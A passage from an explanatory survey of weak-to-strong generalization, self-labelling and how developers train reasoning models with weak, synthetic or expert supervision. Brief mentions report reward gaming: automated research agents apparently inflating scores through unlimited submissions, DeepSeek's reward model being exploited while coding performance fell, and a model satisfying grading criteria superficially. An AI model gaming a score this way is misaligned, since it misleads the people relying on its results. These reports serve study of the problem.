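| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

The trusted answers worked almost as well as true ones. Filtering made a small difference for the two Qwen students but a large one for OLMo2-13B, which had gained almost nothing from the unfiltered answers.

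In the last row, the supervisor solved only about one test problem in 25, yet training on its unfiltered answers gave the student most of the benefit of training on true answers. The supervisor must have done better on the training problems, where 69% of the trusted answers were right. But when Qwen3-8B trained on its own unfiltered answers, it reached 26.8%, hardly more than with the supervisor's. The mathematics training used reinforcement learning, so much of the gain may have come from practice at solving problems, and the source of the answers may have mattered little.

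These figures also show a weakness of PGR, which can be high before the supervisor has contributed anything. Before training on the supervisor's answers, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4%, which was already a PGR of 78% given a supervisor at 52.6% and a ceiling of 87.0%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure gains from the student's own starting score. By that measure, training on the unfiltered answers recovered 87% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-14B, but only 12% for OLMo2-13B.

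The trust network worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the supervisor's internal state, which is unavailable when the supervisor is a person. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognize questions the strong model can already answer. They use the model's own answers for those questions and the supervisor's answers only for the rest. Because this method doesn't need the supervisor's internal state, it would also work with human supervisors, and it would save them time.

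Filtering a weak supervisor's answers also changes which questions remain in the training set. The questions it answers correctly are mostly easy, so keeping only its correct answers leaves few hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that strong models trained on such a set may do poorly on hard questions, and proposes improving the questions as well as the answers.

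How well these methods work depends heavily on the setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a small supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflated the result, although their best method also worked on mathematics and coding. The team tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. The score rose by half a percentage point, which could be chance.

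### Labels without a supervisor

If a strong model needs weak labels only to learn which task to do, it might manage without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had base models label their own training data and compared the results with human labels.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by

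$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - C$$

where x_i is an example, y_i is its label, C is the number of contradictions and α sets the balance. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all of them follow one idea. The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, for instance, and if answer A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. Without this term, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

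The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes when the score falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

Llama models fine-tuned on their own labels did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on true answers. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to school arithmetic problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions. At judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, models fine-tuned on their own labels scored 68.0%, and models fine-tuned on human labels scored 65.5%.

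For that last result, the correct answers in the test were the majority votes of four people, while each training label came from one person. The model had learned to predict the consensus better from its own labels than from individuals' noisier ones. This doesn't show that it understood helpfulness better than people do. As the theory section explained, a vote removes scattered errors, and a model pretrained on the writing of millions of people may already hold something like the result of such a vote.

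On another task, models were clearly better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five people were right 60% of the time. Prompted with its own labels, the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as with true labels, and it did much worse with human labels. The weak supervisors in this comparison were real people, but they labelled only 48 training examples, and just 53.8% of those labels were correct, which is so close to chance that the model could learn very little about the task from them.

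Wen and colleagues also found that the model's own labels worked better for training than true labels they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. A likely reason is that the model's mistakes fall on examples it would have got wrong anyway, whereas random mistakes contradict what it has already learned. Equally accurate sets of labels can therefore differ in how useful they are for training, as Li and Cai found for supervisors.

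Self-labelling fails when the model has no way to infer what people want. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods of this kind favor the labels that are simplest under the pretrained model, which is consistent with this failure. If that is right, these methods can bring out a concept that is already simple for the model, but not someone's private preference.

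Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the simplest idea is often not the truth. They tested several methods, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two arithmetic solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic. The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

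Wen and colleagues tested their method at production scale by training two reward models, one on labels made by the base model and one on production-quality human labels, and using each to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, possibly because human labels are more reliable where answers are clear-cut. People still chose the goal, an answer that is "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the researchers expect that people will still have to write such principles and check how the model interprets them.

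### Are people like small models?

Burns and colleagues raise two objections to their own analogy. One is that human errors may be easier for a strong model to copy than a weak model's errors. In their experiments, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. But pretraining teaches models to predict what people write, including their mistakes, and it had not taught these students to predict a small model's errors. Maia-2 shows how well a model can learn human blunders when that is its task.

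Human errors also have more structure than random noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces labelling mistakes to ambiguous examples, the habits of particular annotators, and changes in the same person from one moment to the next. Those momentary changes may average out over many labels, but habits that most annotators share won't. Small models make systematic errors too, so the difference is one of degree, but it probably makes the 2023 results too optimistic about human supervisors.

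The other objection is that GPT-4's pretraining text contained many correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, so a weak supervisor only had to bring out what the model had already learned. No one has written down answers to problems that no person can solve. A model might learn to solve such problems through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might not bring out that ability as easily. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a newer vision model that was pretrained without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. This is encouraging, but people recognize objects in photographs well, so the experiment didn't test abilities beyond theirs.

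Unlike the small models in these experiments, people can decline to answer, look something up, spend a day on a single example, or explain what a label is supposed to mean. Telling the model "we prefer poems about the sun" would probably have been enough to solve the task that it could not solve through self-consistency.

On questions of preference, people may not be weaker than the models they supervise. In the task where Burns and colleagues got their worst results, the true answers were human preferences, so the small supervisor model was weak because it predicted those preferences badly. People reporting their own preferences don't have this problem as long as they understand the options. They become weak supervisors when they can't understand them, as in Burns and colleagues' example of judging whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run.

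## Strong models trained on weaker models' written reasoning

A written solution can show a good method and still end in a wrong answer, which a bare label can't do. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned strong models on weaker models' solutions, and a later version of the paper contains an example. The problem is about sequences of up to ten sets, made up of whole numbers from 1 to 10, in which each set includes everything in the set before it. The task is to find the last digit of K, the number of such sequences. In a sequence of n sets, each number can enter at any of the n steps or stay out entirely, which makes n + 1 options. Therefore

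$$K = 2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$$

The weak teacher derived this sum correctly but then treated 5¹⁰ as ending in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct digit was 5. That answer is worthless as a label, but the solution still demonstrates a sound argument with one slip.

The student trained on this teacher's solutions answered 5. The paper credits it with fixing the arithmetic, but the student forgot that a number can stay out of every set, and added up 1¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. The correct sum has 11¹⁰ in place of 1¹⁰, and by luck both end in 1, so the two sums have the same last digit. A filter on final answers would again keep the worse solution.

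Training a strong model on a weak model's reasoning is the closest controlled substitute for training a model on reasoning written by a person who reasons less well than it does. The substitute is good only if the student reasoned better than the teacher before training, and in many of the experiments the student didn't.

### Learning from a weak model's solutions and its mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), an early attempt, used Llama2-70b as the student and three much smaller models as teachers. Each teacher trained on half of a dataset with its reference solutions, then wrote solutions for the other half. The student received only those solutions and the questions, not the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the weakest teacher was Gemma-2b, which solved 25.2% of them.

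| How Llama2-70b used Gemma-2b's solutions | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 12–18% |
| Four of them in the prompt, no training | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all of them | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning on those whose answer the student agreed with | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the student's own solutions to the same questions | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuning on both kinds, after a second round | 56.0% |
| The same, then learning from contrasts | 64.5% |

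The student scored below its teacher at first, but far above it after seeing four of the teacher's solutions. Four solutions of uncertain quality can't have taught it much arithmetic, so they probably just showed it how to respond. Fine-tuning on thousands of the teacher's solutions worked much worse because the student also learned to make the teacher's mistakes. On the harder MATH problems, the fine-tuned student scored 10.0%, below the teacher's 11.6%.

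Yang and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the selection stage, the student solves each question with four weak examples in its prompt, and training uses only the questions where its answer matches the teacher's. About 88% of the matching answers were correct. Selection helped a lot, but training on the student's own solutions to these questions still worked much better than training on the teacher's. Both sets had the same final answers, and GPT-4o found the steps flawless in about the same share of each (74% and 73%). The advantage therefore seems to come from wording familiar to the student, as it did when small models learned from reworded human solutions.

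The contrast stage uses the teacher's mistakes as negative examples. The student attempts each question ten times, and if at least six attempts give the same answer, Yang and colleagues treat that answer as correct. In one question, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher overlooked "twice" and answered 15, while the student usually got 25. Preference training then makes the student's correct solution more likely and the teacher's less likely.

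This raised the score by 8.5 percentage points with Gemma-2b as the teacher and by 3.6 points with Llama2-7b. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, the score fell by 0.2 points. So the weak model's errors helped the student in a way that its own errors did not. On the hardest MATH problems, a model trained this way also outperformed one fine-tuned on the dataset's human-written reference solutions.

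The benefits seem to shrink as models improve. Yang and colleagues found that a newer student, Llama3-70b, already performed near its best on GSM8K and MATH when given examples in the prompt, and that training helped little or made it worse. On a harder set of olympiad questions, the full method scored 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for plain imitation, a difference of ten questions out of 313.

### Weak teachers that reason at length

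Yuan and colleagues developed a method called W2SR, in which they fine-tuned students on solutions written by teachers that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning on MATH problems. Each teacher wrote one solution to every training problem. The students had not had reinforcement learning, and all the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives average scores over four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

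| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only | Reinforcement learning on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, from 0.5B | 21.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 41.7% | – | 49.3% |
| Math-7B, from 1.5B | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| 14B, from 1.5B | 30.9% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 47.1% | – | 54.7% |
| 14B, from 7B | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
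| 32B, from 1.5B | 30.9% | 38.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% | – | 59.6% |
| 32B, from 14B | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% | 59.6% |

The students that matched reinforcement learning had teachers that performed about as well as they did or much better. In the three pairs where the student was clearly better than its teacher before training, the student still improved, but even with correct traces it scored about 8 points lower than with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' headline figure is that weak traces recover 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It comes from one test, MATH, with the 1.5B teacher and the 7B student, which had almost the same scores on that test before training (59.0% and 60.2%).

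Filtering mattered most when the teacher was weakest. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's traces lowered the student's MATH score from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. But filtering requires known answers, and a developer who has those can also use reinforcement learning. The argument for W2SR is then mainly that it takes less training time. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-tuning the 7B student on correct traces took one twenty-fifth as long as training it with reinforcement learning, though this figure probably excludes the time spent on the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

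Traces with wrong answers gave the students 65% to 83% of the improvement they got from traces with correct ones. The form of the traces explains some of this, as it did in the earlier experiments that damaged traces in controlled ways. On GPQA, the untrained 7B student scored 14%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give its answer in the expected format. The rest of the improvement may come from mathematics that was mostly correct despite the wrong answer, as in the solution about sets. Yuan and colleagues didn't run this test on any pair in which the student was clearly stronger than the teacher.

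They conclude that a teacher's habit of reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. Traces from the 1.5B teacher raised the 7B student to 71.2% on MATH, while traces from a 32B model without reinforcement learning raised it to 67.2%. On a 40-question contest, the 32B model scored 42.5% and the 1.5B teacher scored 27.5%, but the student trained on the 1.5B teacher's traces scored 52.5%, compared with 40.0% for the student trained on the 32B model's.

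This is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain the result, but weaker evidence that reasoning does, since the small teacher had also practised on MATH and learned to present its answers properly. Ability still mattered among teachers that did reason. Replacing the 1.5B teacher with the 7B one raised the 32B student's MATH score by 11.4 points, although a 32B teacher added only 0.4 more.

### Transferring what training changed

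A weak model's text reflects both what it learned in training and the limits of a small model. Three methods from 2026 try to separate the two by comparing the weak model with an earlier version of itself. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, let the student write its own solutions and score each token v by

$$\Delta(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v)$$

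where the two probabilities come from the weak model after and before reinforcement learning. A token that the training made more likely earns a positive score. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

Suppose at some step the weak model wrote "check" 10% of the time before training and 30% afterward, and otherwise wrote "so". A stronger student writes "check" 40% of the time. Matching the weak model would lower that to 30%. Scoring by the change in the weak model multiplies the student's 40% for "check" by 3 and its 60% for "so" by 0.78. After rescaling, with a penalty of strength 1, "check" rises to 72%.

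The justification is a known result about reinforcement learning with such a penalty. If training has found the best possible policy, Δ summed over a solution equals the original reward, up to a scale factor and a per-problem constant. In that case, comparing the two versions of the weak model recovers the scoring rule, and the student can use it without anyone checking its answers.

| Method, student and test | Weak teacher | Student before | Matching the teacher | Transferring the change |
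|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 56.7% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 72.5% | – | 77.6% |
| Adding the change to the student, Qwen3-8B, four contests | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
| Amplifying the student's own updates, Qwen3-8B, three tasks | 44.0% | 13.2% | 45.7% | 60.8% |

The first two rows are the clearest results in this section for students that were already better than their teacher. R1-Distill-7B reasoned at length and beat the teacher before this training. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities made it worse, but training it on the change in those probabilities made it better. Training worked best when students wrote short solutions. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens lowered one student's score from 48.8% to 45.6%, possibly because the weak model's probabilities are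 unreliable late in a stronger model's solution.

The third row comes from *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method adds the weak model's change to the output scores of the student's starting version, then trains the student to match the result. The student was far behind the teacher in the test shown in that row. Another test used the difference between two untrained models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both weaker than the student. The student's average across four contests rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, though nearly half of the total gain came from one contest.

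Yu and colleagues also found that the transferred change, which came from reinforcement learning, mostly affected words for planning and monitoring a solution, while the difference between a larger and a smaller model affected the solving steps themselves. The student therefore probably gained much of its improvement from the form of the reasoning.

For the last row, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, gave the student ordinary reinforcement learning and used the weak model only to adjust each update:

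$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

Here g is the student's own update, d is the direction in which training moved the weak model, and λ is 0.5. If g has a component of 2 along d and 3 at right angles to it, the adjusted update has components of 3 and 3. A component opposite to d also grows, so the student can move away from its teacher faster as well as toward it. The weak model's change shows where an update is likely to matter, and the correct answers determine whether the student moves along d or against it.

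The students started well behind their teachers here too. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.4% over five points during training, and training on the teacher's correct traces averaged 48.6%. These averages reflect how fast the model learned as well as its final score. In style, including grammar and punctuation, the resulting student was closer to a model trained by reinforcement learning alone than to its teacher.

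The change can still include bad habits. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the weak model learned early in training to write much shorter answers. A student guided by the whole change also shortened its answers and stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues measured the change from a point after the answers had shortened, the student reached 89.5%.

### A weak partner

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the strong model untrained and have a weak model write part of the strong model's reasoning. During training, two copies of a small model take turns extending a shared trace. One copy stays fixed and writes the final answer. The other, the teacher, is trained by reinforcement learning on whether that answer is correct, so it learns to write text that helps the fixed copy. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy.

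In one example, Qwen3-4B alone got 526.5 for the area of an octagon inside a square. Given the teacher's remark that "the octagon is formed by cutting each corner", which is far from a full solution, it subtracted the corners and got the correct area, 567.

Using Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher barely changed Qwen3-4B's scores. On 128 mathematics questions, its score fell from 96.9% to 96.1%, a loss of one question. On 128 logic questions, it rose from 81.2% to 82.8%, a gain of two. In the controls, the mathematics score fell further, to 93.0% with an untrained partner and 89.8% with a partner that had learned to solve problems alone. Ordinary training had made that partner less helpful even though it had improved the partner's own problem-solving.

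Larger models gained more on 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A teacher based on Inkling-Small raised the larger Inkling model's score from 78.1% to 81.6%. It raised Kimi K2.6's score by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra's by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on Nemotron's reasoning limit. Some of the gain for Kimi and Nemotron may come from the procedure, which forces an answer when the shared reasoning reaches its limit, while a model working alone has to finish by itself. The strong models were not retrained, and the teacher's text had no answer filter during the test, so any remaining gain must come from what the teacher wrote or from the interruption.

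### What a person would have to supply

To do what the W2SR teachers did, people would have to write solutions to thousands of problems in a style close to the student's own. The teachers had a large advantage in matching that style because they came from the same model family as their students. The experts who wrote out their thinking on 50 problems produced too few solutions, and their style wasn't close to the student's. A model could reword their text, but then someone would have to check that the new version kept the experts' method.

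Mistakes that most authors share, such as overlooking the word "twice", would again do more harm than scattered ones. But shared mistakes might be useful as the rejected examples in preference pairs, provided the student model usually gets the right answer. This could work even if the authors reason no better than the model, as long as they make mistakes that it might otherwise copy.

Transferring a training change requires the probability of every token before and after learning, which a person can't supply. A substitute could be to fine-tune a small model on a person's solutions and transfer the change in that model, but none of these studies tried it. Yu and colleagues came closest with a variant that shows a small model a correct solution and a wrong one as hints, then transfers the difference between its responses. The student improved, and a person could write both solutions.

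A person could also take the Allspark teacher's place and add remarks while a model reasons. But Inkling-Small learned which remarks help from about 110,000 scored attempts. An expert could try only a few remarks per problem, and would need to know or be able to check the answer to find out which ones worked.

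## What AI developers do with human-written reasoning

AI developers train much larger models than most of the researchers in the last few sections did, but they seldom train the same model twice to see what one ingredient adds. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what they used than of what helped. The most detailed account comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained one reasoning model without any demonstrations, then involved people again to make the next model's output readable.

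### A reasoning model without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models. The team trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. They argued that human examples cap performance and tend to leave out reflection and checking.

The prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, with markers around each. The model made 16 attempts at every question, and a program scored each attempt for a correct answer and the right format. The weight of attempt i in training was

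$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where r is the score. This is the advantage described earlier, divided by the standard deviation, which makes rare successes count for more. If half of the attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Its most common answer across 16 attempts was right 86.7% of the time. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. The team doubled the maximum length of an attempt around then, which may explain some of the change.

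Nobody wrote demonstrations for R1-Zero's training, but the model still relied on human reasoning. Guo and colleagues think the mathematics and code in the base model's pretraining data let it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

People also supplied many of the questions, including exam and contest problems with known answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

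DeepSeek used programs submitted to contest websites to help build tests for checking solutions, without the model having to imitate those programs. It had collected 7,655 programming problems without the hidden tests that the websites use to judge solutions, so it had one of its older models generate new ones. The team ran correct submissions to find and discard faulty tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

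### Rewriting the traces for readers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of examples of what it calls a "human-aligned" thinking process. The DeepSeek-R1 paper's supplement shows that R1-Zero, rather than people, came up with the reasoning in these examples. R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, and the team kept readable attempts with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results.

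The edits mainly changed the presentation. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say their motive was largely commercial, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They also warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

After this first fine-tuning, the team applied reinforcement learning and used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning traces. The team then fine-tuned the base model again on these traces and about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions. Finally, it applied another round of reinforcement learning.

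| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the restyled examples | After reinforcement learning | After the second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
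| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

The base model, not R1-Zero, was trained on the restyled examples, so the gap between its 59.0% on AIME and R1-Zero's 77.9% is not the kind of damage that direct imitation did in earlier experiments. Imitating a few thousand traces raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of R1-Zero's gain. The traces came from a model that had already learned to reason, so this result is weak evidence of how well human-written traces would have worked.

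The final R1 was slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME, by less than one problem in 30, and much better at following instructions. It was worse on the Chinese olympiad and on science questions. Making the reasoning more readable may have reduced accuracy on those two, but R1's training also differed from R1-Zero's in many other ways. Isolating the effect would require repeating R1's training with the unedited traces, and DeepSeek reports no such run.

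### The price of keeping to one language

DeepSeek did test one measure for readability separately. During R1's reinforcement learning, the team added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning trace}}$$

If 50 words out of 1,000 are in the wrong language, the reward is 0.95. A correct answer adds 1, so a correct attempt with any English in its trace outscores a wrong one written entirely in English.

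The reward has more influence than one would expect from those numbers, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, and half score 1.00 for language and half score 0.95. The standard deviation is then 0.025, and the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. On problems the model has mastered, small differences in the language score can therefore drive much of the training.

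Guo and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding language consistency on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its mathematics scores were about the same, and its programming scores were slightly lower. The team accepted the lower scores because people prefer readable text. The effect on R1 itself could be different, since R1 is almost 100 times larger.

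### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a few months before R1 came out. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct mistakes, break down hard steps and change its approach. It doesn't mention human-written reasoning.

Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's developers, was more explicit in a recorded OpenAI talk also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). He said good examples of long reasoning are hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere", so OpenAI had the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. When someone asked whether the training data could explain the improvement, he replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm, but he didn't describe the data. His colleague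 Hongyu Ren said that a smaller version, o1-mini, was pretrained on more reasoning-related text, so the choice of existing text still mattered.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls reading the traces of an early version of o1 that had outscored the team's specialised mathematics systems. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and step back, which he hadn't expected from a model that predicts one token at a time. This is an anecdote, but it matches what DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero.

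Lightman also describes the model's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It got half credit on a problem that most contestants did badly on, but barely started one that they did well on. A developer looking for problems where human solutions could still help would want ones like the second.

None of these statements rules out the possibility that o1's training began with a small set of human-written traces. In *ChatGPT o1*, a video about the model, a commentator says OpenAI revealed in one of its own videos that it did not train o1 on human-annotated reasoning. This claim is second-hand and concerns only the first model in the series.

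People also contributed know-how by designing procedures to choose which of a model's many attempts to submit. OpenAI's contest version of o1 used such procedures, which raised its score at the olympiad from 156 points to 213. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the next model, o3, checked its own solutions instead of using such procedures. Its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2724, compared with 2214 for the contest version of o1. However, o3 was also trained with more reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human procedures would still have helped o3.

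To train models for safety, people at OpenAI write rules instead of examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes training models on the text of the company's safety policies and teaching them to reason about which parts apply to a request. OpenAI says this needs no human-labelled reasoning or answers. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI also says it can't train policy compliance or users' preferences into the chain of thought if it wants to use it for monitoring. That is slightly at odds with teaching models to reason about policies. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose to restyle R1's reasoning for its users.

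### Choosing questions and teachers

Frontier developers keep most of their training data private, so outside researchers have tried to work out good data recipes in the open. Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, used small sets of hard, high-quality, hand-picked questions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) were more systematic. In the OpenThoughts project, described in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, they ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying one choice at a time. In each, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight tests in mathematics, programming and science.

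| Choice | Options compared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | Best of 27 / worst of 27 | 38.8% / 21.6% |
| Author of mathematics questions | A model / people (best source of each) | 38.1% / 37.4% |
| Number of sources for programming questions | Two / sixteen | 41.3% / 36.4% |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Random / approved by a GPT model | 41.6% / 40.0% |
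| Teacher for programming questions | QwQ-32B / DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2% / 42.3% |

The source of the questions mattered a lot, but whether people or a model had written them made little difference. Harder questions helped. For programming, the best filter was to have a model rate the questions' difficulty and keep the hardest. For mathematics and science, the best filter was to have a model answer the questions and keep those with the longest answers.

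Checking the teacher's answers didn't help. As in earlier experiments, traces with wrong answers may still have been useful, and filtering may have removed some of the harder questions.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the tests, by 23% on one. QwQ-32B and the student come from the same developer, so QwQ-32B's text may have been more familiar to the student, but Guha and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

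They also found that 16 answers to each question worked about as well as, or better than, the same number of answers to different questions. This approach suits a model far better than a person, because a model can easily produce 16 solutions to the same problem.

Training on the final dataset of 1.2 million examples raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 8.0% to 53.3%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 38.0%. Guha and colleagues report that their data also outperformed s1's and LIMO's, so careful selection by hand had no lasting advantage over an automated process developed through many experiments.

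These experiments can't show how useful human solutions are, because the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a new answer even when a question already had one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes two Nemotron models for programming contests that were similarly trained on curated problems with synthetic reasoning. The larger model was only fine-tuned, while the smaller one also had reinforcement learning, with rewards based on running its code.

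### What developers buy from experts

Developers still pay experts a great deal, mostly in fields where no program can check the answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. A single task took hours. According to the article, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good.

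A list of criteria can turn expert judgment into a score for reinforcement learning. Suppose a lawyer writes ten equally important criteria for a memo, such as naming the governing statute and noting the filing deadline. The model being trained makes four attempts, and a grader model finds that they meet 5, 6, 8 and 5 of the criteria. The average is 6, so training makes the third attempt more likely and the first and fourth less likely. The criteria can score any number of attempts, including ones better than the lawyer's own ideal answer, which shows one way to write the memo.

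Models can also learn to exploit such scores. When DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For tasks without a reliable score, it used human annotation to create fine-tuning examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Grading against written criteria may be harder to exploit than one overall judgment, but a model could still learn to mention the filing deadline without giving the right date.

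Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compiles public job listings, found that on December 4, 2026 the typical advertised rate for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. One Mercor listing that month, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offered $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of how well models interpret mineral exploration data. These are only advertised rates, and the work can be unsteady. According to the Mercor feature, one worker's project stopped without warning two days after she joined.

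At $90 an hour and three hours a task, 1,000 expert tasks would cost $270,000. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1-Zero and R1, including creating the fine-tuning data, at $294,000, excluding the base model, staff and annotators. Expert writing is therefore expensive even compared with the training that uses it, which gives developers a reason to prefer work they can reuse, such as problems and criteria.

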